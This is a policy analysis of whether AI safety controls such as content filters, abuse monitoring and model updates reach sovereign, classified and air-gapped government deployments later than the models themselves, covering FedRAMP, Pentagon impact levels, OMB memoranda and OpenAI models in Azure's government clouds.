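# Do safety controls lag capabilities in sovereign and restricted AI deployments?

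## Restricted AI deployments and how to measure a safety lag

Most people who use a large AI model reach it over the internet, through a service that the developer or a cloud company runs for anyone with an account. Governments often cannot use it that way. Their data may be secret, the law may require it to stay in the country, or they may not want a foreign company to be able to switch the service off. Companies therefore also offer their models in restricted deployments, which are separate environments open only to approved users, such as a government cloud or a classified network. A sovereign deployment runs under a single state's legal and operational control, often to limit dependence on foreign providers. An air-gapped system has no physical or logical connection to the public internet, so the vendor has no ordinary live link to it.

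Commercial AI services come with safety controls, which are measures meant to prevent, detect or correct harmful use or behaviour of a model. Some are part of the model. Others are separate software or teams at the vendor, and moving the model to a new environment does not move them with it. Once it is clear what counts as a control and who can operate it, finding out whether these separate controls arrive with the model, months later or never is mostly a matter of comparing dates.

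### Where a model can run

A government AI service often involves two companies, the laboratory that trained the model and the cloud operator whose machines run it. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run it.

In the simplest commercial service, the laboratory holds the weights, processes every prompt on its own systems and can change the model quickly. Microsoft, by contrast, hosts OpenAI's models in its own cloud, Azure, and says that prompts and outputs there are not available to OpenAI and that the models do not interact with any service OpenAI runs. OpenAI's staff therefore cannot watch for misuse on Azure, even in the ordinary commercial version. The arrangement can differ between models in the same catalogue. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, the company's documentation and help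 site, Anthropic runs the Claude models that Microsoft offers, on infrastructure that Anthropic manages, and processes the prompts.

A government region is a walled-off part of a commercial cloud. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has one called GovCloud, where US citizens on US soil operate physically and logically isolated machines. The model weights are stored on those machines, and AWS decides which models and updates go onto them. AWS promises that no operator, including AWS and the laboratories, can access prompts, outputs or weights while the model is running. However, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores some traffic for abuse detection on Bedrock, its service for using models, and its staff may review what automatic classifiers flag for certain models. These details can vary by region.

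Secret and Top Secret clouds are more isolated. AWS describes its Top Secret cloud as completely isolated, both physically and by network, with round-the-clock support from US citizens who hold security clearances. The weights are again on the operator's machines, but most of the operator's own employees, and presumably nearly all of the laboratory's, cannot enter the place where they are kept. When AWS brought Bedrock into this cloud, it said in *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that it neither retains customers' queries nor shares them with model providers. It also deferred several Bedrock features and further models to later releases, so the cloud operator also controls how quickly new software arrives.

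Disconnected hardware sits on the customer's premises. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes a system that needs no connection to Google and that the customer hosts, controls and manages. To install the software, someone downloads it on a machine with internet access, carries it in on an external drive, and compares a checksum (a short code computed from the files) to confirm that nothing has changed on the way. The weights are then in the customer's building, but the customer may not be able to read or copy them. Google sees no prompts unless the customer chooses to send some.

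Some on-premises deployments are still connected. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) distinguishes the air-gapped product from a connected one that also runs in the customer's data centre but whose software Google manages. Microsoft similarly lets customers of its disconnected appliance choose between limited connectivity, which it says makes support and updates simpler, and an air-gapped mode in which they always have to import and export data. For a safety control, the type of connection may matter more than the location of the data centre.

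A national cloud is set apart mainly by legal and staffing restrictions. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which serves the European Union as a whole, is the clearest example from a large American operator. AWS states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that only EU residents located in the EU control the cloud's day-to-day operations, including data-centre access and technical support, and that it has no critical dependencies on infrastructure outside the EU. AWS still holds the weights, handles the prompts and installs the updates, but through its European staff. Unlike a classified cloud or an air-gapped rack, this kind of sovereign cloud can stay connected to the internet, and its design does not prevent the operator from monitoring use.

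### Five kinds of control

Whether a safety control still works after a model moves to a restricted deployment depends mainly on where the control operates. Controls that run inside or beside the model can work in an isolated environment. The move disables controls that need the vendor's staff to see the traffic or access the machine.

Laboratories train models to decline certain requests. This behaviour is part of the weights, so an unmodified copy refuses on a classified network much as it does on the public service, even without a link to the vendor. However, versions may differ in how well they refuse. Microsoft warns that GPT-5.4 carries a higher risk than earlier versions of producing explicit content, and of producing harmful content when summarizing. It recommends that customers check their filter settings before launch and monitor afterwards. Safety with such a model depends more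 on the controls outside it. Refusals may also differ because the laboratory trained a customer's version differently or because the customer trained the model further.

Content filters are software, separate from the model, that checks prompts or outputs and blocks or flags prohibited material. Azure's filters score text in real time for several categories of harm and act when a score passes a set threshold. Microsoft applies them to all the models it sells directly, except audio models such as Whisper. A filter can run without a live connection, but someone has to install it alongside the model. It also has its own versions and can be missing where the model is present. Microsoft's *What is Foundry Local on Azure Local?* introduces a system for running models on local hardware, including at disconnected sites. It lists access keys, identity checks and encrypted connections among the system's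 protections, but mentions no content filter or abuse monitoring. This is weak evidence because an overview can leave things out, but a buyer should not assume that either is included.

Provider monitoring, also called abuse monitoring, is the provider's search for patterns of prohibited use across accounts. It is slower than a filter but looks at more. On Azure, algorithms look for recurring signs of misuse and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and outputs for review, first by AI models and then, if necessary, by people. The human reviewers are Microsoft employees who need a manager's approval for access, use secured workstations, and can see only material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days for most OpenAI models, while for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 it keeps all traffic for that long, with exceptions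 for some customers. In both cases the data stays with AWS and does not go to the model's developer.

This control does need a live link, or at least a provider employee with access inside the restricted environment. In a Secret cloud, the operator's cleared staff could in principle do the work, but the laboratory's ordinary trust-and-safety team could not. On an air-gapped rack, nobody outside can do it. Human review also conflicts with confidentiality. An intelligence service would regard a Microsoft contractor reading its analysts' questions as a breach. When AWS tells agencies that no operator can read their prompts, it gives up human review of what they do to the same extent.

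Customer oversight tools let the agency supervise the system itself, using logs, evaluations and guardrails that it can configure. Google's gateway for on-site AI, which Sambi announced, traces and logs every call to a model. AWS offers Bedrock Guardrails, which customers can use to filter content, remove personal information and restrict topics. These tools can run without the vendor, but someone has to install them, configure them and read the results. An "evaluation tool" added to a government cloud may also do nothing for safety in the usual sense. Azure OpenAI Evaluation, which scores a model's answers, has nine categories of test, including factual accuracy and valid formatting, but Microsoft notes that it supports no risk and safety metrics, such as scores for violent or hateful content. Microsoft has also offered customers a report on potentially abusive users of their own applications,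 which it says is not the same as its own abuse monitoring. The customer has to send an identifier for each user, and it acts on the findings itself.

Guardrails could fit into two of these categories, so it makes sense to classify them by who is responsible for them. They count as content filters if the provider switches them on by default and as oversight tools if the agency has to configure them, even if the underlying software is identical.

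The last control is the power to update or withdraw a model, which matters if a laboratory discovers after release that the model is easier to misuse than expected. In Azure Government, Microsoft automatically upgrades some types of deployment when a model version retires, if a matching replacement exists in the region, but customers who have reserved their own capacity must migrate themselves. A retired model returns only an error message. AWS can suspend a customer's access to a model, or to Bedrock as a whole, for breach of its terms. These controls all require a live connection. On a disconnected site, the vendor can publish a better version, but a person has to bring it in. Microsoft's *Deploy Foundry Local as an Azure Arc extension in a disconnected environment* instructs the customer to download and import a software package, then install everything from a local store. The old model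 keeps working until the customer does this, and any recall depends on the contract and the customer's cooperation.

### Three measures of delay

The capability lag is the time between a model's commercial release and its arrival in a restricted deployment. The control lag is the same interval for a safety control. The uncovered period is the time the model is in use in the restricted deployment before the control arrives. It is zero if the control arrives first or on the same day.

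Two invented cases show how these can diverge. Neither year in them is a leap year.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial release of the model | 1 January | 1 January |
| Commercial release of the control | 1 January | 1 January of the previous year |
| Model reaches government | 1 March | 1 March |
| Control reaches government | 1 June | 1 March |
| Capability lag | 59 days | 59 days |
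| Control lag | 151 days | 424 days |
| Uncovered period | 92 days | 0 days |

In case A the model arrives at the end of February, after 31 + 28 = 59 days. The control arrives at the end of May, after 151 days, so officials use the model without it for 92 days. In case B the control has been on commercial sale for 365 days longer, so its lag is 365 + 59 = 424 days. That is nearly three times the 151-day lag in case A, but officials never use this model without the control.

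The uncovered period equals the control lag minus the capability lag minus the control's head start, which is the number of days the control was on commercial sale before the model. If the result is negative, the uncovered period is zero. Case A gives 151 − 59 − 0 = 92 days, and case B gives 424 − 59 − 365 = 0 days. A long control lag is therefore poor evidence of danger when the control is much older than the model. It may still reflect the vendor's priorities, and agencies using an earlier model during the 424 days in case B did not have the control.

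Commercial customers can also go uncovered for longer than government users. Suppose that in case A the vendor had invented the control only in the spring and released it everywhere on 1 June. The control lag would be zero and the government's uncovered period would still be 92 days, but commercial customers would have been uncovered for 151 days. Such a gap results from how quickly laboratories release models, not from the restricted deployment. Any claim that government users are worse off should therefore include the commercial figure for comparison.

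Until a control arrives, its lag can only be recorded as a minimum. On 1 May in case A, an observer would know that the control had been on commercial sale for 120 days and that the model had been in government use without it for 61. The observer would record "at least 120 days" and "at least 61 days", each with the date of the count. Statisticians call such observations right-censored. Leaving them out would make the average delay look shorter than it is, because the slowest controls would be missing. Treating the minimums as final figures would also understate the delay. If the model is retired before the control arrives, the uncovered period ends then, but the control lag still has no final value.

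Some of these open counts may never close. Directions on Microsoft (2024), an analyst firm that follows the company, says in an August 2026 update that the arrival of Azure services in Azure Government is not entirely predictable or assured. In July 2025 Microsoft told Azure Government customers that it had not enabled every feature of abuse monitoring there. Microsoft's April 2026 list of models for the same cloud does not mention abuse monitoring, so it does not show whether the missing features have since been enabled.

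### Available, authorized, removed or replaced

"Arrival" can mean two things. A model or control is technically available once a customer can switch it on, and it is authorized once the government has formally decided that the service is secure enough for a given class of data. AWS lists the two separately, referring GovCloud customers to one list for the models in each region and another for their certification status. Either event can come first. In its list of services under FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, AWS notes that customers may still be able to use a service that is not yet in scope.

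The measured lag depends on which event is used. If the model in case A became available on 1 March but received authorization only on 1 April, and agencies waited for it, the real uncovered period would be 61 days instead of 92. Using the same event for both model and control matters most, because pairing a model's availability with a control's authorization creates an artificial delay. Authorization should also not be mistaken for a safety review. According to the AWS list, the Bedrock certification covers secure transmission, the execution environment, access controls, encryption and monitoring. These protect the system and its data, but none of them concerns which requests the model will carry out.

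Even if a restricted deployment nominally includes a control, that control may work differently than in the commercial version. Microsoft cautions developers that Azure Government may lack some features of its global cloud and may configure others differently. Establishing feature parity, meaning that the restricted version offers the same features as the commercial one, therefore requires checking each setting.

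Some missing controls are late, meaning that the vendor intends to deliver them but has not yet done so. The three measures work well for these. Other controls are omitted because the vendor chooses not to offer them in that environment or because the design rules them out, as an air gap rules out live monitoring. Counting the days that omitted controls have been missing would wrongly suggest that they are coming, so it is better to record the omission and the reason for it.

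Customers can also have a working control removed. On Azure, customers approved for modified abuse monitoring are exempt from prompt storage and human review, though automated review may continue. They can check an account setting to verify that storage is off. Only "managed customers" can apply for full control over content filters, and that group was closed to new customers, according to Microsoft. AWS lets eligible customers request that their data not be retained for most OpenAI models. None of these exemptions is limited to governments. A control removed at an agency's request is not lagging, but the agency still uses the model without it, so it should be recorded as a removal, along with who requested it where possible.

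In other cases, the customer's own control replaces the vendor's. Microsoft said its monitoring in Azure Government was incomplete and made customers there responsible for reasonable technical and operational measures to detect and limit misuse, while content filtering stayed on by default. An agency that logs every prompt and has staff to read the logs may supervise its users more closely than Microsoft would. The vendor's control is still absent, but the uncovered period for misuse monitoring ends when the agency's substitute starts working, a date that agencies rarely publish. However, an agency sees only its own users, while a provider can notice the same pattern of misuse across several customers' accounts. The agency would also be investigating itself if its leaders were responsible for the misuse.

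## What US cloud authorization examines and how long it takes

Before a federal agency puts its data into a cloud service, an official must accept the security risk in writing. At civilian agencies, most of the evidence for that decision comes from FedRAMP. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set up the programme in 2011 so that many agencies could reuse one security assessment, and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies have their own approvals for more sensitive data. Vendors have long complained that these reviews are slow. Whether the reviews explain why safety controls arrive late depends on what reviewers examine and which changes must wait for review.

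### From application to approval

*Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the older route. The provider first has to find a sponsor, an agency that wants the service enough to review it. The provider then completes a security plan, which lists the requirements and the measures that meet them. An outside assessor hired by the provider tests the system and reports its weaknesses, and the provider schedules fixes. The agency reviews the whole package, raises any problems with the provider, and signs an authority to operate if it is satisfied. After that, FedRAMP's own office checks the assessment and lists the service for the rest of the government. Other agencies can reuse the package, but each still signs its own authorization.

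This route is now called Rev5, after the fifth revision of the catalogue of security controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. GSA announced a second route, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. It replaces much of the written narrative with "Key Security Indicators", measurable results that a provider's systems can largely produce automatically. It is also meant to remove the need for a sponsor, which FedScoop describes as often expensive and time-consuming to obtain.

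FedRAMP also changed its vocabulary in 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). It now calls its own approval a "certification", to avoid confusion with an agency's authority to operate. The old Low, Moderate and High levels became Classes B, C and D, and a new Class A serves providers who plan to move up later. Class C is for systems whose failure would seriously harm an agency or individuals. Class D is for systems whose failure could cause severe or catastrophic harm, typically in law enforcement, emergency services, finance and health.

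Some of the new rules limit how old the evidence can be. For a Class D application, FedRAMP (2026) requires a package the provider has checked in the past seven days and an independent assessment from the past three months. If the assessment is older than that but no more than nine months old, an assessor can refresh it by reviewing only what has changed. A provider that wants to move from Class C to Class D has to apply for a new certification.

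### Defense and intelligence approvals

The Pentagon's Impact Levels build on FedRAMP. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) takes the FedRAMP evidence, adds military requirements and grants a provisional authorization. Individual military organizations rely on that authorization for their own decisions. IL2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information. IL4 covers controlled unclassified information, and IL5 covers the more sensitive part of it and unclassified national security systems. IL6 covers information classified up to Secret.

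Approval at one level does not carry over to the next. AWS lists its model service, Bedrock, at every level from IL2 to IL6, but lists Bedrock AgentCore, a separate service for running AI agents, only up to IL5. An outside assessor is still reviewing AWS's coding assistant, Kiro, for IL6, and a few other services have reached the later stage, DISA review. An agency on a Secret network may therefore have Bedrock but lack newer products that commercial customers use with it, whether those products add capabilities or oversight.

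Intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 503, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2008. Under it, officials in each agency decide whether to accept a system's risk, and agencies are encouraged to accept one another's assessments. These decisions aren't listed publicly as they are in the FedRAMP marketplace, so outsiders usually learn about them from vendors' announcements. That makes it much harder to measure a lag in a Top Secret cloud than in a civilian one.

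### What the assessors test

The Class D baseline in the Rev5 rules is a long list of NIST controls that sets demanding requirements for conventional security. The provider must require multi-factor authentication, limit staff to the access they need, and watch for unusual account activity. It must encrypt data in transit and manage the keys. It must log events, protect the logs from tampering, review them, and raise an alert in real time when logging fails. It also needs a tested plan for handling and reporting incidents, including what to do when information ends up somewhere it should not be.

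The list also includes penetration tests and "red team exercises". In the NIST catalogue, red-teamers act as attackers trying to break into the system, while at AI laboratories they try to get a model to produce something harmful. If a tester could make a model reveal another agency's documents, that would be a finding. But the encryption, access controls and logs could all work perfectly while the model gave an authorized user instructions for a weapon.

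None of the baseline's controls requires an assessor to check whether a model refuses harmful requests, how often its filters miss them, or whether it has dangerous capabilities. The remaining parts of the baseline cover matters such as malicious code, software flaws and suppliers. The lack of model-specific checks is unsurprising because NIST published the fifth revision in September 2020, before the public release of ChatGPT. An assessor could examine model behaviour in a broader risk assessment, but a provider can meet the baseline without this. The scope of AWS's Bedrock certification is consistent with this interpretation.

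Logging comes closest to a safety control because an agency that records prompts can later search them for misuse, but this only works if someone reviews the logs. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies. For three of the eight systems, the agencies gave no evidence that they collected and reviewed audit logs. The three included both systems at the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose own policy requires the logs. GAO did not name the systems, which may not involve AI, and a sample of eight cannot represent the whole government. Still, the findings are a reason for caution when a vendor leaves misuse monitoring to the customer, as Microsoft did in Azure Government.

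### Times and costs

At the start of fiscal 2025, in October 2024, FedRAMP was by its own account "a program operating in crisis". Nearly 90 services were waiting, and FedRAMP (2025) had planned to finish only 50 authorizations that year. It attributed some of the trouble to the closure of a joint board that had run another route to approval. By June 2025, FedRAMP (2025) was reporting reviews of 30 days or less, and Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) gave a GSA estimate of about five weeks. The published figures measure different things:

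| Source and date | What it measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Business Software Alliance, a trade group, December 2023 | Review of a new product | 12 to 18 months |
| Business Software Alliance, December 2023 | Review of a significant change | 4 to 12 months |
| FedRAMP, on the start of fiscal 2025 | Final authorization | Over 1 year, at times almost 2 |
| FedRAMP, on the start of fiscal 2025 | Whole process for a new service that found a sponsor | 2 to 3 years |
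| FedRAMP, June 2025 | Rev5, from submission to authorization | 30 days or less |
| Nextgov, citing GSA, August 2025 | Authorization since the launch of 20x | About 5 weeks |

The 30 days begin when a provider submits a finished package, so comparing them with three years does not show how much faster the whole process has become. They exclude the search for a sponsor, the engineering work and the outside assessment, all of which providers named to GAO as obstacles. As an example of the engineering work, two providers had to change how their services encrypted data. None of these figures covers the whole process both before and after the reform.

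The improvement at the final stage does look real. FedRAMP authorized 49 services in fiscal 2024, according to FedScoop, and 144 in fiscal 2025, by its own count. It had cleared the backlog by the end of fiscal 2025, partly by assigning nearly all its staff to the work and partly by narrowing the review. FedRAMP previously tried to eliminate all risk itself, but the final check now focuses on whether agencies have the information they need to judge the risk. Some of the time saved therefore comes from shifting scrutiny to the agencies.

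Even the fast route has had delays. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports 26 complete applications to the first pilot between 30 May and 18 August 2025. The first approvals came in late July, within two months of the pilot's opening, but reviewers finished reviewing only 13 applications during that phase. Demand was higher than expected, and then a government shutdown stopped meetings with providers from 1 October to 13 November.

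Cost estimates vary even more than the times. Five agencies told GAO what they spent on sponsoring authorizations from 2020 to 2022. Nearly all the figures were between $69,000 and $400,000, but a few were as low as $12,000 and one was $706,000. Eight providers reported between $300,000 and $3.7 million each. One provider's figure of about $367,000 covered only the outside assessor, while a small business that reported $3 million also counted staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. OMB had never told agencies which costs to track. A company that sells only a monitoring or filtering tool could face roughly the same costs as a company selling a popular model, with much less revenue to cover them.

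### Priority for AI services

In August 2025 GSA began prioritizing some AI services for FedRAMP authorization. One condition was that the service could meet the requirements of the 20x pilot within two months of qualifying (GSA, 2025). FedRAMP added ChatGPT to the list of prioritized services on 2 September. In January 2025 FedRAMP had removed an earlier framework for prioritizing emerging technology, after President Trump rescinded several of his predecessor's orders.

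*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that by early November 2026, Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, had become the first company to earn a Class C certification under the finished 20x rules. ChatGPT held a pilot Class C certification, and Google's Gemini for Government held a pilot Class B certification. Nearly 100 products, including one from Anthropic, had begun the process. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot-certified products widely but admits it lacks the data to show this.

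No product had a 20x certification at Class D. FedRAMP published proposed requirements for a Class D pilot only in October 2026. Until 20x opens at Class D, an AI service for the most sensitive unclassified civilian work has to go through the older Rev5 route or run inside a cloud that already has Class D certification. AWS, for example, lists Bedrock at Class C in its ordinary US regions and at Class D in GovCloud. However, FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) makes the new rules mandatory from 1 January 2027 and ends applications for new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027.

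Priority has therefore shortened the wait for general-purpose chatbots at the lower and middle levels. Safety controls receive no similar priority. A laboratory could presumably include its filters in the service it submits, but the security baseline does not require them for approval.

### When a change needs a new review

Once a service has approval, the rules on changes matter more than how long a new product takes to get approved. Under the old process, a provider had to submit a Significant Change Request and wait for permission. FedRAMP later acknowledged that "a few overburdened agency security teams" had held up new features for the whole government. If the trade group's estimate of 4 to 12 months was right, a laboratory might have had to wait up to a year to use a better filter in a government system.

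In February, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) opened a process to existing Rev5 services that let them notify their customers of a change instead of first asking permission to make it. OMB had called for this in a 2024 memorandum on cloud security. Adoption was optional, and FedRAMP hoped most Rev5 providers would switch by the end of 2026. The process becomes mandatory in January 2027, but existing Rev5 services have a grace period until 1 June.

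FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes by their effect on security. Routine maintenance needs no notice. An "adaptive" change, which improves a service without significant new security risks, needs notice within 10 business days after the provider finishes it. A "transformative" change alters the service's risks or the customer's responsibilities, and needs notice 30 business days in advance, or about six weeks, with a second notice 10 business days before work starts. FedRAMP itself gives the addition of a model to an approved AI service as an example of an adaptive change, provided that no new service receives federal data. It does not discuss safety filters, so their places in this table are inferences from its other examples:

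| Change | Category | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a model to an approved AI service | Adaptive | Within 10 business days afterwards |
| Regular update to an existing filter | Probably routine | None |
| New filter that runs inside the approved system | Probably adaptive | Within 10 business days afterwards |
| New monitor that sends prompts to an outside company | Probably transformative | 30 and 10 business days beforehand |
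| Urgent fix during an emergency or incident | Any | Afterwards |
| Move from Class C to Class D | Change of class | New certification |

Most safety fixes should therefore no longer have to wait for FedRAMP. The main exception is a control that sends government data somewhere new, as some provider monitoring does. FedRAMP can also require a provider under a corrective action plan to get advance approval. The emergency exception would cover a breach, but it is less clear that it would cover a newly discovered jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals), since a jailbreak need not put any data at risk.

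Treating a new model as an adaptive change makes sense if the only concern is where the data goes, but less sense if the concern is also how the model behaves. A new version can be much more capable than the one the agency approved, or more likely to produce certain harmful content, as Microsoft warns of GPT-5.4. Under these rules, a provider could add such a model to a certified service and tell its customers up to two weeks later. The provider would have to send an analysis of the business or security impact, but not safety test results.

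Amazon's scope policy seems to favour controls over models. AWS treats every generally available feature of a certified service as in scope unless it specifically excludes the feature, and assessors test it at the next opportunity. Individual models have a separate certification list. A filter that AWS ships as a feature of Bedrock could therefore be in scope before any assessor has tested it, while a customer would still have to look up the model. If such a filter were missing from GovCloud, FedRAMP would be an unlikely explanation, and Amazon's engineering priorities would be a better one. However, this advantage depends on AWS offering the control as a feature of a certified service. AWS lists AgentCore as a separate service, so Bedrock's certification does not cover it automatically, nor would it cover a safety product that AWS sold separately.

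### What OMB asks of agencies that use AI

Federal rules on how AI behaves come from different documents. In April 2025 OMB issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on agencies' use of AI and M-25-22 on buying it. M-25-21, the more important for safety controls, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in conditions that reflect expected real-world use and write an impact assessment. An agency without access to the model can test it by sending queries and observing the answers, or have the vendor run the agency's test data.

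After deployment, the agency has to monitor the system for poor performance and harmful effects, train the people who operate it, maintain human oversight, and offer those affected a way to appeal. OMB gave agencies a year to put these practices in place and told them to stop using high-impact systems that did not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after determining in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer has to track these waivers, reassess them every year, and report them to OMB.

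In December 2025 OMB added a memo, M-26-04, that applies to purchases of large language models. It mainly concerns truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, two principles from an executive order that President Trump signed in July. It also directs agencies to obtain documents such as the vendor's acceptable-use policy and a model card, which describes a model and its limitations. These documents could show an agency some of the laboratory's safety evidence, but an agency can have them without having the laboratory's filters.

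These requirements come closer to model safety than anything in FedRAMP, but they depend on how an agency uses the model. A model that helps decide benefit claims would probably count as high-impact, while the same model drafting emails probably would not, even though it could answer a dangerous question equally well in either role. The agency is also responsible for the testing, and few agencies are likely to have a laboratory's expertise in subjects such as biological weapons.

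M-25-21 and M-25-22 exclude AI in national security systems, a legal category that covers classified networks and many military and intelligence systems. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a separate framework for AI in these systems that prohibits some uses and sets minimum practices. A model on a Secret network can therefore go through a demanding security review without being subject to the main civilian rules on testing and monitoring.

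### Delay or independent check?

There is good evidence that authorization has held back safety fixes. FedRAMP concluded that its requirements had effectively forced companies to build separate government versions that were "less effective, lower quality, and more expensive" than the commercial ones. Nearly every service it authorized in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was a separate government version. Four providers told GAO they had to duplicate functions such as vulnerability management in a separate federal environment. A company with two versions has to install each improvement twice, and a safety team with limited time will presumably start with the version that has more users.

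Defenders of the reviews can reply that updates carry risks too. In 2020, attackers got into several US agencies by hiding malicious code in a routine update from the software company SolarWinds. A content filter processes every prompt that passes through it, so a badly designed or compromised one could expose everything an agency's staff ask the model. A government has good reason to want someone other than the vendor to examine such software before it reaches sensitive data.

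The strength of this reply depends on the quality of the check, and the record is mixed. In a ProPublica investigation, *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, Dudley and Burke (2026) reported that federal reviewers in 2024 found Microsoft's security documentation for a major cloud product inadequate. For years the company had not fully explained how it protected sensitive information as it moved between servers. The reviewers could not vouch for the product's security, but the government approved it anyway. The outside assessors also work for the providers they assess, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Even a rigorous review would have assessed a filter's security without showing whether the filter worked.

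There are therefore good reasons to review the security of new filters, but they do not justify waiting months for an update to software that reviewers have already accepted. FedRAMP's 2026 rules are more sensible because they let most changes go ahead and reserve the long notice period for those that move data or alter the service's risks. However, DISA and the intelligence agencies still make their own decisions for classified systems, so slow review remains a more plausible explanation for a missing control there than in a civilian cloud.

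Faster approval does not necessarily reduce the time that officials spend using a model without a given control. If review delays both the model and its filter by six months, that time stays the same. Review lengthens it when the model is already in use and the fix has to wait for approval. Speeding up only the model's approval also lengthens it. If the filter already arrives after the model, delivering the model 90 days sooner and the filter no sooner adds 90 days without the filter.

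## OpenAI models in Azure Government, Secret and Top Secret clouds

Microsoft has supplied OpenAI's models to the US government since 2023, at first from its commercial cloud and later from three separate government clouds. Azure Government is for sensitive but unclassified work. Azure Government Secret and Azure Government Top Secret are air-gapped and hold classified data. Agencies use the models in all three through Azure OpenAI, a service that is now part of a larger product, Microsoft Foundry. OpenAI now also has its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, but Microsoft's clouds have the longer record.

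That record is good enough to measure how late most of the models arrived, but it contains much less about controls. Old copies of Microsoft's documentation show some of the controls Azure Government lacked and when it lacked them. Microsoft publishes no feature list for the two classified clouds.

### From commercial access to classified approval

In June 2023, Microsoft let Azure Government customers send prompts to OpenAI models in its commercial cloud, since Azure Government hosted none itself. An agency's applications and stored data stayed in Azure Government, and only its encrypted queries went to the commercial cloud, over Microsoft's own network. On 1 August, Microsoft (2023) announced FedRAMP High approval for the commercial service, so agencies that needed that level could also use it directly.

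This did not help agencies with more sensitive data. In October, *Delivering Cutting-Edge AI Solutions to US Government* (Ling, 2023) set out Microsoft's plan to put the service inside Azure Government in early 2024 and preview it for selected national security customers in the classified clouds that summer.

Microsoft met the first date and beat the second. It launched the service in Azure Government on 6 February 2024 and invited agencies to experiment while it applied for FedRAMP High, according to its *Azure OpenAI service is now available in Azure Government* (2024). It announced that approval 188 days later, on 12 August, in *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service within the FedRAMP High* (2024), along with the arrival of a newer model, GPT-4o. On 3 September it updated the announcement to add the Pentagon's approval at IL4 and IL5.

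GPT-4 had meanwhile reached the Top Secret cloud. The press coverage shows how easily an announcement can be mistaken for permission to use a system. On 7 May 2024, Manson (2024) reported Microsoft's statement that US intelligence agencies could now safely use the technology on top-secret information. A senior executive told her that no major language model had run fully cut off from the internet before. The same day, DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) reported that Pentagon officials could use the model only after the government accredited it. William Chappell, a Microsoft technology chief, would not predict when that would happen.

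Authorization for the Top Secret cloud took 254 days. Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) announced on 16 January 2025 that the service had been authorized under Intelligence Community Directive 503, and by then it offered GPT-4o. DefenseScoop's *OpenAI's GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use* later described the GPT-4 deployment as being for testing. Approval at IL6, for the Secret cloud, followed in early February. Microsoft did not publicize it until 16 April, when Phillips's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) gave the February date, so an announcement can come two months after the approval.

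| Date | Cloud | Event |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Commercial, reached from Azure Government | Government customers can query OpenAI's models |
| 1 August 2023 | Commercial | FedRAMP High approval announced |
| 6 February 2024 | Azure Government | Azure OpenAI launches |
| 7 May 2024 | Top Secret | GPT-4 in place for testing, not approved for wider use |
| 12 August 2024 | Azure Government | FedRAMP High approval announced; GPT-4o available |
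| 3 September 2024 | Azure Government | IL4 and IL5 approval announced |
| 16 January 2025 | Top Secret | Authorization announced, with GPT-4o |
| Early February 2025 | Secret | IL6 authorization |
| 15 January 2026 | Secret and Top Secret | GPT-5.2 available |
| 9 September 2026 | Azure Government | GPT-5.6 and the Foundry Agent Service available |

The months between GPT-4's arrival and its approval should not count as ordinary use without safety controls, since only testers had access. The delay may even have led to better controls. Chappell told DefenseScoop that accreditation would involve working out with the government how to harness the model, deploy it and present it to users. That is broader than the security checks FedRAMP requires, although neither side has published what the accreditors asked for.

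### How long the models took

Microsoft's model lists give a date for each version, normally the day OpenAI released it. For example, they date GPT-5.2 to 11 December 2025, the day OpenAI launched it according to TestingCatalog. The lags below use these dates, with three exceptions. The lag for GPT-4 uses OpenAI's public launch on 14 March 2023, and those for GPT-5.6 and the Agent Service use dates from Microsoft's own commercial announcements. Where only stored copies of a list are available, the lag given is a minimum or a maximum.

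| Product | Commercial release | Restricted cloud | Arrival | Capability lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Top Secret | 7 May 2024 (testing only) | 420 days |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Azure Government | 12 August 2024 | 91 days |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Top Secret | 16 January 2025 (authorization) | 248 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | Azure Government | After the July 2025 list | At least 78 days |
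| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | Azure Government | By April 2026 | At most 168 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Secret and Top Secret | 15 January 2026 | 35 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Azure Government | Not listed in May 2026 | At least 141 days |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | Azure Government | 9 September 2026 | 62 days |
| Foundry Agent Service, current version | 16 March 2026 | Azure Government | 9 September 2026 | 177 days |

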